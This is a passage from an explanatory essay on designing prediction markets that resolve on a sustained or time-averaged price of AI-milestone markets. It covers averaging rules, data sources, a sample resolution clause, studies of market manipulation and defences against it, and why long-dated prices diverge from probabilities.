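for some s from 1 to 10. In words, the fund has to close at least 35% lower than it did at most ten trading days before. The formula is more precise than the sentence above it on the page, which requires the fall "within a period of 10 consecutive trading days". Ten days have ten closing prices and only nine steps between them, while the formula allows ten steps.

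The original threshold was a 20% fall in the fund's price. A commenter called xjp objected that this would only take the fund back to its price of three months earlier. Another trader thought 30% or 40% would do, and the creator, dfish, settled on 35%. But xjp still thought a criterion of 10 or 20 days was too short, because a fund could "easily go down 50% but a little too slowly" to meet it. The Nasdaq, for example, fell for a long time after its peak in 2000 and took about 15 years to recover fully.

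If the fund lost 4% every trading day for 20 days, it would lose 56% of its value, but the market would not resolve YES because the fund would lose only 33.5% in any ten of those days. A fund that fell 36% in a week would count as a popped bubble even if it recovered fully in the next month.

xjp proposed a fall of 40% from any peak, with no recovery of more than half the loss within a year. From a peak of 100, the price would have to drop to 60 and then stay at or below 80. This is a streak rule, and it is slow. Nobody could confirm a crash in December 2026 until December 2027. dfish replied that "popping" suggests something quick and that they weren't interested in a bubble's whole life cycle.

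For a market with "pop" in its title, dfish's reading is defensible, and it gives traders an answer within days. But it would be a poor way to measure whether opinion about AI had changed permanently. A compromise would be to compare the fund's average close over a month with its average three months earlier. That would count the slow 56% fall but not the one-week plunge, though it would delay resolution by a few weeks.

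xjp also disliked changing the criteria after people had bet. dfish answered that there had been only one other holder at the time and that the stricter threshold did that person no harm. Between April and June 2026, traders put the chance of a pop at 20% by the end of 2026 and 43% by the end of March 2028.

### How far a brief move shifts an average

If the price moves from a to c for h hours and then returns, a TWAP over T hours changes by

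(c − a) × h / T

If someone pushes a market from 40% to 95% for one hour, the 24-hour average rises by 55 × 1/24 = 2.3 points, to 42.3%. The seven-day average rises by 55 × 1/168 = 0.33 points, to 40.3%. A touch rule at 50% would resolve YES.

To raise the average from 40% to 50%, the price would have to stay at 95% for 10/55 of the window. That is 4.4 hours out of a day, about 30 hours out of a week, or 61 hours out of two weeks.

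A median resists brief moves even better, since a move of any size has no effect on the verdict until it covers about half of the readings. But it also ignores the size of real moves. A market that spends 51% of the window at 49% and the rest at 90% has a median of 49% and an average of 69%. Most people would say that traders in that market expected the milestone to be reached, but the verdict based on the median is NO.

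#### Window length against delay

Park and colleagues describe the main trade-off in choosing T. A longer window makes the average harder to move and also less up to date. The delay depends on how far the price moves. If the price jumps from a to a new level c and stays there, a TWAP over the latest T hours reaches b after

T × (b − a) / (c − a)

| Lasting move | 24-hour window | 7-day window | 14-day window |
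|---|---|---|---|
| 44% to 52% | 18 hours | 5.3 days | 10.5 days |
| 40% to 95% | 4.4 hours | 1.3 days | 2.5 days |

Even a long window responds quickly to decisive news, but it responds slowly when the new price is barely above the level, which is also when waiting is most justified. In the invented history, the price had been at 52% for only nine days when the fortnight ended. Another 28 hours at that price would have brought the average of the latest 14 days to 50%. A seven-day TWAP starting on 8 February would already have given YES, at 52.0%.

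Averaging the price over a week or two adds only a small delay for a contract on AGI by 2031. For a contract on this month's best model, a one-day average is more sensible, because a two-week average would mix prices from before and after a new release.

### An AI market that resolves on an average

At least one AI-milestone market uses an average price. Manifold's *Will the linked market average >= 40% in September 2025?* is based on another Manifold market, on whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2027. It resolves YES if that market's probability averages at least 40% over September 2025, in UTC. Its creator, Floris van Doorn, planned to use a script to average the exact percentages in Manifold's data and to compare the unrounded result with 40%.

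Van Doorn thought the linked market was overpriced and wanted a bet that would pay out sooner. Trading closed on 15 August, before the month-long averaging window began. The window was meant to make the result harder to manipulate. Only ten traders took part. Kalshi's and Polymarket's AI contracts seem to resolve only on events and leaderboards, so the design has hardly been tried with real money.

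The rule is mostly good, but it has two gaps. It refers to "the average percentage" without specifying the weights. A script that averaged the probability after each trade would give busy days more weight than quiet ones, and could produce a different figure from a time-weighted average price (TWAP). The rule also doesn't cover a linked market that resolves early. Gemini reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, so the linked market could have resolved before September began, and it is unclear what price a resolved market has.

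One trader's comment suggests that the method of averaging might not have mattered. Some time before the 2024 contest, the linked market stood at 52%, and a market on gold by 2025 stood at 32%. If no AI won by 2025, the chance of a win by 2027 should fall to about

(52 − 32) / (100 − 32) = 29%

On this reasoning, the price in September 2025 would be either close to 100% or well below 40%, and almost any rule would give the same result. Van Doorn answered that other news could intervene, since a bronze medal in 2024 and a silver in 2025 would keep the price high. Still, the reasoning is useful to question writers, because a level between the two prices where the market is likely to settle is much safer than one at the current price.

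Averages are more common in contracts on the price of Bitcoin. Kalshi's rules for one of these, as reprinted by pmxt, use the average of 60 readings of a price index taken in the last minute, rounded to two decimals.

### Choosing the data

#### Last trade or midpoint

Suppose someone buys a contract at 55 cents on Monday morning. Bad news comes out that afternoon, traders move their orders to a bid of 40 cents and an ask of 46, and nobody trades again until Thursday. For Tuesday and Wednesday, the time-weighted average price (TWAP) is 55 cents if the rule uses the last trade and 43 cents if it uses the midpoint. The midpoint is closer to what traders believed, and it is nearly always the better choice when trades are rare, provided the rule doesn't use it when the spread is wide.

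Kalshi's *Get Market Candlesticks* describes data that someone writing a rule can use to measure a sustained price. A candlestick gives the opening, highest, lowest and closing price for a period. Kalshi publishes separate candlesticks for the bid, the ask and the trades, for periods of a minute, an hour or a day. A rule that uses "Kalshi's hourly price" could therefore mean any of several numbers.

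Missing trades can also produce what looks like a real price. When a contract has never traded and has no open orders, Polymarket's data service returns a last price of 0.5 as a placeholder. A script that doesn't check for this would record a 50% chance, which is just enough to satisfy a rule with a threshold of 50%.

#### Sampling interval and time zone

When an average uses only a few readings, the hour at which they are taken matters. In the invented market, 14 daily readings at noon UTC miss the spike and average 49.1%. Noon Eastern time is 17:00 UTC in February, in the middle of the spike, so 14 readings at that hour average 51.7%. A rule that specifies "noon" without a time zone could produce either average. Hourly readings reduce the spike's effect because it makes up 2 of 336 readings instead of 1 of 14.

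A brief spike can still distort the average if the price in each interval is approximated from a few values. The exchange trade.xyz settles some contracts using five one-minute candlesticks, and calculates the price for each minute as (high + low + close) / 3. If a contract at 40% spiked to 95% for one second and then returned to 40%, that minute would count as 58.3% and the five-minute average would be 43.7%. The true TWAP would be 40.2%. Using closing prices would avoid giving the one-second spike a third of a minute's weight, and using a full record of price changes would be better still.

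Rule writers should also check how long price data will remain available. Polymarket guarantees one-minute prices for 7 days, five-minute prices for 60 days and thirty-minute prices for 90 days. After 90 days, traders disputing a result may have nothing finer than three-hour data. A single Polymarket request for a stated range covers at most 15 days and includes the start time but not the end time. Kalshi allows up to 5,000 periods per request, so two weeks of one-minute data takes five requests, while hourly data takes one.

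#### Gaps, outages and settlement

If the exchange was open for an hour and nobody traded, the old price still stands, and the usual practice is to carry it forward. For this purpose, Kalshi can supply the last candlestick from before the window, with its price fields empty and the earlier close in a field for the previous price. But if the exchange was down, nobody could have corrected the price, so it is fairer to leave those hours out. Whoever writes a streak rule has to specify whether an outage breaks the streak, pauses it or counts toward it.

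Carrying prices forward needs a time limit. Without one, a single trade could supply every reading in a fortnight's average.

Settlement can also distort an average price. The data company Dune publishes hourly Kalshi prices with gaps filled in, and it sets the closing price for the hour when a market settles to the outcome. If a market stood at 52% for 23 hours and settled at NO (0%) in the 24th, the day's average of closing prices would be 49.8%. The rule should therefore say how to treat the hours after the reference market resolves.

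#### Rounding and ties

An average of 49.6% rounds up to 50%, so a rule has to specify whether to round the average before comparing it with the threshold. Using the unrounded average is simpler. The rule should also cover an average that exactly equals the threshold. Manifold's linked market resolves YES at exactly 40%, while trade.xyz's standard yes-or-no template resolves NO unless the average is strictly above the threshold.

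### A measurement clause ready to use

The clause below uses a 14-day TWAP with hourly readings. It suits a long-dated reference market on Kalshi, where anyone can download the closing bid and ask for each hour. For a reference market on Manifold, the clause would use the site's unrounded probability instead of the midpoint in item 3. The dates, the level and the limits are easy to change.

If the milestone happens during the window, item 6 counts the remaining hours at 100%, because confirmation is stronger than any forecast.

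1. This market resolves YES if the average price of the reference market from 00:00 UTC on 1 February 2027 to 00:00 UTC on 15 February 2027 is 50% or more. It resolves NO if the average is lower. Items 5, 6 and 7 list the only cases in which traders get a refund instead.
2. The reference market is the YES contract linked in this market's description. No other contract may replace it.
3. The resolver takes one reading at the end of each hour in the window, 336 in all. Each reading is the midpoint between the exchange's closing bid and closing ask for that hour. A midpoint is valid only if both a bid and an ask exist and they are no more than 10 cents apart.
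4. If an hour has no valid midpoint but the exchange was open for trading, the resolver uses the latest valid midpoint from the previous six hours, including hours before the window. If there is none, or if trading was halted at the end of the hour, the reading is missing. Placeholder prices and last-trade prices do not count.
5. The average is the sum of the available readings divided by their number. The resolver does not round it before comparing it with 50%. If more than 33 readings are missing, traders get a refund.
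6. If the reference market resolves before the window ends, every later reading is 100% after a YES resolution and 0% after a NO resolution. These readings replace any prices that the exchange shows from the moment of resolution. If the exchange cancels the reference market or resolves it in any other way before the window ends, traders get a refund.
7. If the exchange changes what counts as the milestone, who may reach it or the deadline after this market opens and before the window ends, traders get a refund. A clarification that leaves all three unchanged has no effect.
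8. The resolver is the person named in this market's description, who may not hold a position in this market or the reference market. By 00:00 UTC on 17 February 2027, the resolver downloads the exchange's data and publishes all the readings and the calculation.
9. Anyone may report an error in the next 48 hours. The resolver corrects any mistakes and then resolves the market. Changes that the exchange makes to its data after that do not affect the result.

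## Protecting the measured price from manipulation

A second-order contract pays out based on a price that its own holders can change. Someone who owns enough YES contracts may profit overall by buying at a loss in the reference market to raise its price above the required level.

### When manipulation pays

Suppose a trader holds N second-order YES contracts that pay $1 each. If trading in the reference market would raise the chance of a YES resolution by g, that trading is profitable on average when

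N × g > L

where L is the expected loss on the reference trades. L is usually much smaller than the amount the trader spends, because they receive contracts in return. If they buy qᵢ contracts at each price aᵢ, and a contract is really worth v, the loss before fees is

L = Σ qᵢ × (aᵢ − v)

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) estimates how much one-sided trading usually accompanies a five-point price move on Polymarket. Among contracts with a detectable effect, the median was $21,773 overall and $8,144 for technology contracts.

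Suppose YES is worth 46 cents in a technology market of that size, and a second-order contract has a level of 50%. A manipulator spends $8,144 to push the price from 46 to 51 cents. At an average price of 48.5 cents, the manipulator buys about 16,800 contracts and loses 2.5 cents on each, or $420. If the manipulator also holds 1,000 second-order contracts and the push raises their chance of resolving YES from 20% to 90%, the expected gain on them is $700. The push then earns $280 on average. With fewer than 600 second-order contracts, it would lose money.

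This calculation suits a snapshot rule. A long average makes manipulation more expensive only if other people trade against the manipulator. Under a 14-day TWAP, the manipulator might have to keep the price at 51 cents for two weeks by buying whatever others sell at that price, losing 5 cents on each contract. If others sell 1,000 contracts a day, this adds $700 to the loss and makes the attack unprofitable. If they sell only 100 a day, it adds $70 and the attack is still profitable.

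Publicity is another possible motive, and its value to the manipulator belongs on the left of the inequality. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated the cost per quoted move by dividing the cost of a five-point move by the share of large moves after which journalists quoted the market's odds within a week. It was roughly $0.7 million to $1 million for both obscure and prominent markets, although a manipulator could recover most of that by reselling the contracts. In technology markets, they found no consistent rise in press citations after large moves. A second-order contract is probably the more direct incentive to manipulate an AI market.

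### Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract

The best evidence that traders respond to this kind of incentive comes from bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if bitcoin's price after five minutes is at or above its starting price. A new contract starts every five minutes, day and night. Holders of these contracts are in the same position as holders of a second-order contract, because they can change the price that decides their payout by trading bitcoin.

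Polymarket took the price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Arbitrage keeps prices on these exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of each other, so a push on Binance, the largest, soon spreads to the rest and moves the combined price. The push can be small because bitcoin's price typically changes by only 0.066% in five minutes.

The contract launched on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading from then until 8 April with trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any of these short contracts. They split each five-minute interval into ten-second parts. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds, relative to most of the interval, was 50% larger than before, and the price moves were 15% larger. About a tenth of the final move then reversed within ten seconds, which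 had not happened in the 2025 period.

The reversal suggests that the trades were not based on new information about bitcoin's value, which should move the price for longer than ten seconds. The pattern was also strongest when a push was most likely to change the result. When a contract stood between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, the final burst of trading was almost four times as large as in other intervals, and about a quarter of the price move reversed.

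#### How the study identified manipulators

Dai and colleagues first looked for intervals that ended with unusually large net buying or selling. They divided the size of the net buying or selling in the last ten seconds by the median size for the first 25 parts of the same interval. They labeled the top tenth "manipulated", a total of 1,613 of 16,073 intervals, all with a ratio of at least 16.11. The ratio does not use Polymarket prices or information about which side won. These intervals were disproportionately common on weekends and during the Asian and overnight hours, and Binance trading was quieter than usual in the minutes before the final ten seconds.

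The pushes often changed the result. In some manipulated intervals, the push went against a side that Polymarket traders gave at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end. The underdog won 34.2% of these intervals, compared with 1.0% in normal intervals.

To find out who profited, Dai and colleagues classed a wallet (a blockchain account) as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated intervals and made at least $2,000 from them in total. Of 243,155 wallets, 821 qualified. Together they gained $8.2 million in the manipulated intervals, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million. In normal intervals, the 821 wallets roughly broke even.

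The $8.2 million figure is less certain than the evidence of the pushes. The definition selects wallets that made money, so luck alone would also produce a group with large gains in the chosen intervals and none elsewhere. The Binance data don't identify traders, so nobody knows which of the 821 wallets, if any, belonged to the people trading bitcoin in the last ten seconds. The underdogs' win rate is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the wallets.

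#### Could the trades have been hedging?

Market makers might have caused the final burst without meaning to affect the result. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying bitcoin. Those purchases would push up the price and help the "up" side win.

Dai and colleagues give two replies. The first is that a contract priced near 0 or 100% barely responds to small changes in bitcoin's price, so its seller has almost nothing to hedge, yet pushes overturned a third of the contracts with one side at 90% or more. This reply is convincing for a contract at 99% but weaker for one at 90%. If bitcoin's short-term price changes follow a bell curve, a contract at 90% is still 44% as sensitive to bitcoin's price as one at 50%, compared with 7% for a contract at 99%.

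The second reply is that the timing of the purchases doesn't fit hedging alone. The market makers' exposure grew steadily during the 300-second interval, to about 1,350 contracts as the last ten seconds began. A market maker who was hedging would have bought some bitcoin along the way, but the matching purchases had not appeared after 215 seconds, and about $1.7 million of net buying came in the last ten seconds. Some late hedging would be natural because an undecided contract becomes more sensitive to bitcoin's price as the end approaches. Hedging may therefore explain part of the burst, but deliberate manipulation better explains most of it.

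#### Longer contracts and an averaged price

Polymarket's 15-minute bitcoin contract used the same price source but showed little sign of manipulation. The final burst of trading was only 7% larger than expected, with no detectable effect on the size of price moves and no reversal. The contract was the most heavily traded of Polymarket's short crypto contracts at the time, so a lack of money at stake does not explain the weak effect. In Dai and colleagues' model, a push is profitable only when the price is still close to its starting level. After 15 minutes, bitcoin has usually moved too far from that level for a final push to change the outcome.

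On 7 August 2026, Polymarket replaced the single price readings for the five-minute contract with 30-second time-weighted average prices (TWAPs), and a week later it lengthened the averaging window to 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now has a sixth of its former effect on the final price. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second average.

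| | 12 February to 8 April | 20 May to 6 August | 14 August to 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final price | Single reading | Single reading | 60-second average |
| Extra order imbalance in the last ten seconds, compared with 2025 | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Extra price movement in the last ten seconds | 15% | 7% | None detectable |
| Underdog's win rate after a push against a favorite at 90% or more | 34.2% | 27.1% | 2.5% |
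| Underdog's win rate in normal intervals | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

(The favorite's chance is the price ten seconds before the end in the first two periods, and 60 seconds before it in the third.)

In the 79 days before the switch to a 60-second average, 921 wallets met the same definition of manipulator and made $7.4 million in manipulated intervals. In the 79 days under the 60-second average, only 323 of them were still trading, and the group made about $8,000 in such intervals. The 921 wallets' total profit across all intervals fell from $6.3 million to $0.4 million.

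Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because a group chosen for its past profits usually does worse later. The underdogs' win rates are again the better evidence, and they returned almost to normal. The researchers also checked whether manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute, and found little sign of it. (The switch doesn't help to separate manipulation from hedging, since averaging also reduces the need to hedge in the last few seconds.)

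### Attacks on an average

The 60-second average withstood a ten-second push on the price in one of the world's busiest markets. MetaDAO's decision markets also rely on a time-weighted average price (TWAP), but they have far less trading to protect it.

When someone proposes an action to MetaDAO, traders can exchange dollars and META, the organization's token, for "pass" and "fail" versions of each. They trade pass tokens for pass dollars in one market and fail tokens for fail dollars in another. After the decision, they can redeem only the versions that match it. Delphi Digital reports that a proposal to build a product called Futard.io failed.

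Requiring a 3% margin between the two averages prevents a tiny price difference from deciding the matter and makes manipulation more expensive, but it won't stop someone with enough to gain. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a proposer who asks an organization to pay their own company $1 million for unnecessary work. Traders think the token is worth $0.98 if the proposal passes and $1.00 if it fails, and the required margin is 2%. The proposer therefore has to hold the pass price at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents per token. They could buy up to 25 million tokens at that price before the overpayment used up the $1 million.

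A failed attack on a decision market also costs the manipulator little. If the proposal fails, everyone gets back the fail version of what they put in, including a manipulator who overpaid in the pass market. Someone who manipulates an ordinary reference market gets no such refund and still owns the overpriced contracts if the attempt fails.

#### Limits on sudden moves

To limit the effect of sudden price moves on the average, MetaDAO's program updates its recorded price at most once a minute and caps how far that price can move at each update. Alea Research lists the TWAP's sensitivity, the margin and a minimum level of liquidity among the settings each organization can choose.

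Suppose the recorded price can move by at most one percentage point per minute, and someone pushes a market from 40% to 95% for ten minutes. The recorded price climbs to 50%, then takes another ten minutes to fall back. The push raises a 24-hour average by only 0.07 points, compared with 0.38 without the limit. The limit also delays the effect of real news. A lasting move from 40% to 95% takes 55 minutes to register in full, but that delay hardly matters in a two-week average. The limit gives no protection against a manipulator who holds the price up for days.

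Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* (2024), an audit of MetaDAO's program, found that the TWAP kept accumulating after a proposal's trading period ended. A large late price move could reverse the result if nobody finalized it immediately. MetaDAO accepted the risk for the time being. A second-order market can avoid this by fixing the exact end of its window, so that a slow resolver doesn't give manipulators more time.

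A longer window also gives opponents more time to respond. *KIP-84*, a proposal to the online arbitration service Kleros, would have lengthened the window for a similar test from 24 hours to seven days because one day seemed too short for token holders to trade. It would also have required the market to maintain a minimum liquidity for the whole week.

#### When a longer average costs no more to attack

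*TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) describes a way to manipulate the TWAPs that blockchain programs calculate from token prices. The attack distorts the price in a single block, which is a batch of transactions that the blockchain processes together. It is cheaper than the well-known attack, which holds the price at a false level for many blocks. For these averages, the paper challenges the common assumption that the cost of manipulating a TWAP rises in proportion to its length.

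A brief attack can work because a token's price has no upper limit. To raise an average over 100 blocks by 10%, an attacker could keep the price 10% too high throughout, or raise it to 11 times its true level for one block. The second option is even cheaper if the attacker cooperates with someone who produces two blocks in a row. The attacker can then distort the price in the first block and reverse the trades at the start of the second, before anyone else can profit from the false price. Mackinga and colleagues found that this reduces the cost by orders of magnitude. When Ethereum changed how it chooses block producers and this made such attacks more likely, the lending service Euler moved several markets from TWAPs to Chainlink prices, according to *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*.

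Prediction markets are less exposed to this attack because a contract can't cost more than $1, so even an extreme price has to last a long time to move a 14-day average much. But that protection depends on measuring the price continuously.

If a rule takes one reading at the end of each hour, as the 14-day clause does, a manipulator only has to control the price at those moments. Suppose the best bid is 40 cents and the best ask is 46, for a midpoint of 43. Just before each reading, the manipulator could place a bid at 45 cents, which lifts the midpoint to 45.5, and then cancel it. This costs nothing unless somebody sells to them first. A good remedy is to read the price at one random minute in each hour, and to choose those minutes after the window has closed. The manipulator would then have to keep the bid in place for most of the two weeks.

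### Does manipulation wear off?

Older research suggested that manipulation is only a minor threat. In 2009, Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued that a manipulator can even make a market more accurate, because someone who pays too much for YES gives other traders a profit motive to research the question and bet against the manipulator. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf examined attempts to manipulate American election betting in the early twentieth century. They also placed 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 presidential election, and concluded that the effects soon faded. In an experiment at racetracks, Colin Camerer placed bets and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

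*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) found in a much larger experiment that the effects can last. The experiment used 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers raised the price by five points in a random third of the markets, lowered it by five points in another third, and left the rest alone. This created a ten-point gap between the first two groups.

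| Time after the trades | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

These results weaken the case for rules that rely on averaging. If upward and downward pushes work equally well, a single five-point push at the start of a 14-day window would raise the average by about four points. The manipulator wouldn't have to keep trading to hold the price up, because most of the change would remain.

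Rasooly and Rozzi found similar results when they repeated the experiment with four-point pushes in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. The average push cost only $15.72. The gap shrank over the next six days but did not disappear, and the sample was too small to show whether real money made prices recover faster.

#### Why some prices recover and others don't

In the main experiment, prices recovered more in busier markets. Within a week, they recovered by 33% in markets with an above-median number of traders and by 17% in the others. The recovery was 51% in markets with above-median trading on the previous day and 19% in the rest.

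Traders also need a reason to believe that the price is wrong. Prices recovered by 47% in a week when the same question was on Metaculus, and by 23% when it wasn't, although this difference could be due to chance. A trader who sees 55% on Manifold and 50% on Metaculus has a reason to sell. Without a second estimate, they may assume that the buyer knew something they didn't. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, prices did not recover when traders based their beliefs entirely on the market price.

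*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a simulated election market. A large trader with a biased view moved the price in proportion to their share of the money in the market. The distortion was temporary, but was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds.

Distant deadlines also weaken traders' incentive to correct a manipulated price. If a manipulator pushes a YES contract worth 46 cents up to 51, anyone who notices can buy NO for 49 cents when it is worth 54, an expected return of about 10%. That is an excellent return on an election two weeks away. But a trader who buys in February 2027 on a question about AGI before 2031 can expect only about 2.5% a year unless the price falls back sooner, and could probably earn more elsewhere.

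Hanson and Oprea's argument therefore applies best to markets where informed people have money available and can expect to profit soon. Busy election markets meet those conditions better than AGI contracts do. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment is the closest evidence on slow AI markets, but they excluded markets that would resolve after 2025 and noted that very long-running ones might be easier to manipulate. There may be no study of deliberate attempts to move the price in AI markets with deadlines years away, or of second-order markets based on them. The best guess is that a modest push would last at least as long in these markets as it did in the experiment.

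### The US standard

Under Core Principle 3, exchanges regulated by the CFTC may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Dai and colleagues discuss this rule together with CFTC staff advisory 26-08. The rule applies to Kalshi but not to a play-money site such as Manifold. The word "readily" matters because someone with enough money can move almost any price, so an exchange has to show only that manipulation would be difficult.

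Exchanges can make contracts on financial prices harder to manipulate by basing settlement on more than the final trade. CME Group's hourly event contracts settle on a volume-weighted average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on its Nasdaq-100 stock index settle on prices from the exchange's closing auction, which combines orders from many traders.

A contract on the price of a Kalshi AGI market would be much harder to defend under this standard. Those markets have so little open interest that a fairly small purchase could decide the result. A two-week average would help, but the exchange would also have to explain who would likely trade against a manipulator during those two weeks. The rule doesn't prohibit second-order contracts outright, and one based on the average price in a busy market would be easier to defend.

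### Limiting what a manipulator can win

If a thin market is the only suitable reference, its price may be impossible to protect, but the writer of the second-order market can still limit the reward for moving it. Together, holders of YES could gain at most $1 per contract from a false result, so manipulation can't be profitable if fewer than L contracts are outstanding, where L is the loss in dollars from moving the reference price. In the technology market with a $420 loss, a limit of 400 contracts would be enough.

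The same calculation shows when a reference market is too thin to use. Kestrel, the smallest of the three hypothetical markets, had a price of 66% and $150 of orders within five cents of it. Someone who bought all of those orders would overpay by at most $11, so anyone with more than a dozen second-order contracts might profit from pushing the price. No useful real-money market could operate under a limit that low. Kestrel would be acceptable only as a reference for a play-money market, and even there some users would push its price to improve their ranking.

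The choice of level also affects how easily a trader can manipulate the result. A push changes the result only when the price would otherwise finish just short of the level. If the reference market stands at 46%, reaching a level of 50% takes a four-point push, while reaching 65% takes a 19-point push, which would cost far more and look suspicious to other traders. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their small pushes lasted partly because the new prices still looked plausible.

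If the measured price is the median of three reference markets, a manipulator must move at least two of them. Traders can also compare a distorted price with the other estimates, which may have helped prices recover in the Manifold experiment. But a manipulator can choose the two markets that cost least to move, so adding two markets like Kestrel to a busy one would make the result easier to manipulate than using the busy market alone.

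## Reading a sustained price as a probability

A price can hold steady for months without manipulation and still be a poor estimate of an event's probability. For much of 2025, NO contracts on Polymarket's "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" cost about 96 cents. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Gebele and Matthes (2026) offer a better explanation in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*. A buyer who was certain of NO would have earned about 4.2% by locking up the money for most of the year, which was about what government bonds paid, and so had little reason to pay more.

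### Prices that nobody gains by correcting

Suppose a trader could earn a yearly return of r elsewhere, and a contract resolves in T years. A dollar at resolution is worth only this much today:

D = 1 / (1 + r)^T

A trader who puts the chance of YES at q values a YES contract at qD and buys it only below that price. The same trader values a NO contract at (1 − q)D and buys it only when the YES price is above 1 − (1 − q)D. Between these limits is a no-trade band, where the price may be wrong but correcting it isn't profitable.

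With q at 5%, r at 5% and four years to go, D is 0.823. The trader buys YES when its price is below 4.1% and buys NO when the YES price is above 21.8%. So a YES price of 20% could last for months even if every trader agreed that the milestone had a 5% chance. A 14-day average of 20% would then measure the price accurately, even though no trader thought the milestone had a 20% chance.

| Traders' belief | 1 year left | 4 years left | 10 years left |
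|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% to 9.5% | 4.1% to 21.8% | 3.1% to 41.7% |
| 50% | 47.6% to 52.4% | 41.1% to 58.9% | 30.7% to 69.3% |
| 95% | 90.5% to 95.2% | 78.2% to 95.9% | 58.3% to 96.9% |

The band is always 1 − D wide, but for an unlikely milestone it extends far above the probability and only slightly below it, because a bet against the milestone ties up most of a dollar for a small gain. Fees and spreads widen the band.

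The band can narrow if a trader expects to sell early, once others notice the error. It can also narrow because the trader with the lowest r sets the limit, so one patient person with enough money can correct a price that everyone else ignores. The band therefore gives the largest error that can last, and the typical error may be much smaller.

#### How large the error is in practice

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews a study by Page and Clemen of more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 Intrade markets. Prices were fairly accurate when a market was near its end. When the end was far off, likely events were priced too low and unlikely ones too high, by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

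Gebele and Matthes studied Polymarket contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. The gap between what these contracts paid and what they cost grew by about 6 cents for each extra year until settlement. Adjusting for an assumed return of 3% to 7% a year on buyers' locked-up money removed 48% to 88% of that pattern, which supports the view that much of the gap compensates buyers for waiting. However, they excluded markets whose prices later reversed sharply, which removes some favorites that lost. A longer wait leaves more time for a reversal, so the exclusion could have created part of the pattern.

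Maresca found a much smaller effect in simulated markets, where language models traded on events with known probabilities. Moving the resolution date from four days to two years away added 0.72 points of bias. The simulated traders had the same information in both cases, whereas real traders know less about distant events. Language models may also trade more rationally than people, so the bias in real AI contracts could well be higher.

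### Interest and loans

If an exchange pays interest at rate i on open positions, the trader gives up only about r − i by holding them. In Maresca's simulation, interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait. It also raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

Kalshi began paying interest on positions in October 2024 at 4.05% a year. The rate is now 3.50%, according to Kalshi's help page, and it can change at any time. Only US users with an average balance of at least $250 qualify. Kalshi calculates the interest from last traded prices, so a trader who buys at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 earns interest on half the original stake.

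If traders share a belief, a price p can persist when that belief is anywhere from 1 − (1 − p)/D to p/D. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 stood at 44% on 3 April 2026. For traders who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, that price is consistent with any belief from 33% to 53% if their positions earn no interest, and from 41% to 47% if they do. Even with interest, someone who expects 10% a year from shares would leave the price alone at any belief from 29% to 56%.

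Polymarket pays a 4.00% "holding reward" only in listed markets, all of which concern elections or geopolitics, so AI contracts don't earn it. The reward might even make AI contract prices less accurate as probabilities. Gebele and Matthes point out that a trader can hold both YES and NO in a listed market and collect 4% with almost no risk, which raises the return the trader will want from an unlisted market. They see no clear sign of this effect yet.

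Some Polymarket events with several outcomes free up money in another way. If only one of eight companies can win, someone who holds NO on seven of them will win at least six of those bets. Polymarket lets them exchange the seven contracts for $6 in cash and a YES contract on the eighth company. If waiting for resolution would normally take 4 cents off the price of a near-certain NO contract, the exchange cuts this discount to about 0.6 cents. This could work for a market on which company has the best AI model, but not for a single yes-or-no contract on AGI.

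Manifold relies on loans rather than interest on positions. According to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), the site introduced 5% interest on positions in January but soon removed it, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it. Manifold then brought back free daily loans, alongside "margin loans" that cost 0.03% a day, or 11.6% a year with compounding. It capped each user's total loans at their net worth, and one trader who had reached the cap complained of having "no way to invest" in a three-year market where they saw a return of over 5%.

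A free loan only partly narrows the band unless it covers the whole stake. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that to remove the cost of waiting, the site would have to return the full price of the bet immediately and collect it at resolution. The table applies different loan terms to the earlier example, with a 5% belief, four years to resolution and a 5% return available elsewhere.

| Terms | Prices not worth correcting |
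|---|---|
| No interest or loan | 4.1% to 21.8% |
| 3.5% interest | 4.7% to 10.5% |
| 4% interest | 4.8% to 8.7% |
| Free loan of half the stake | 4.5% to 14.2% |
| Trader must borrow at 11.6% | 3.2% to 38.7% |

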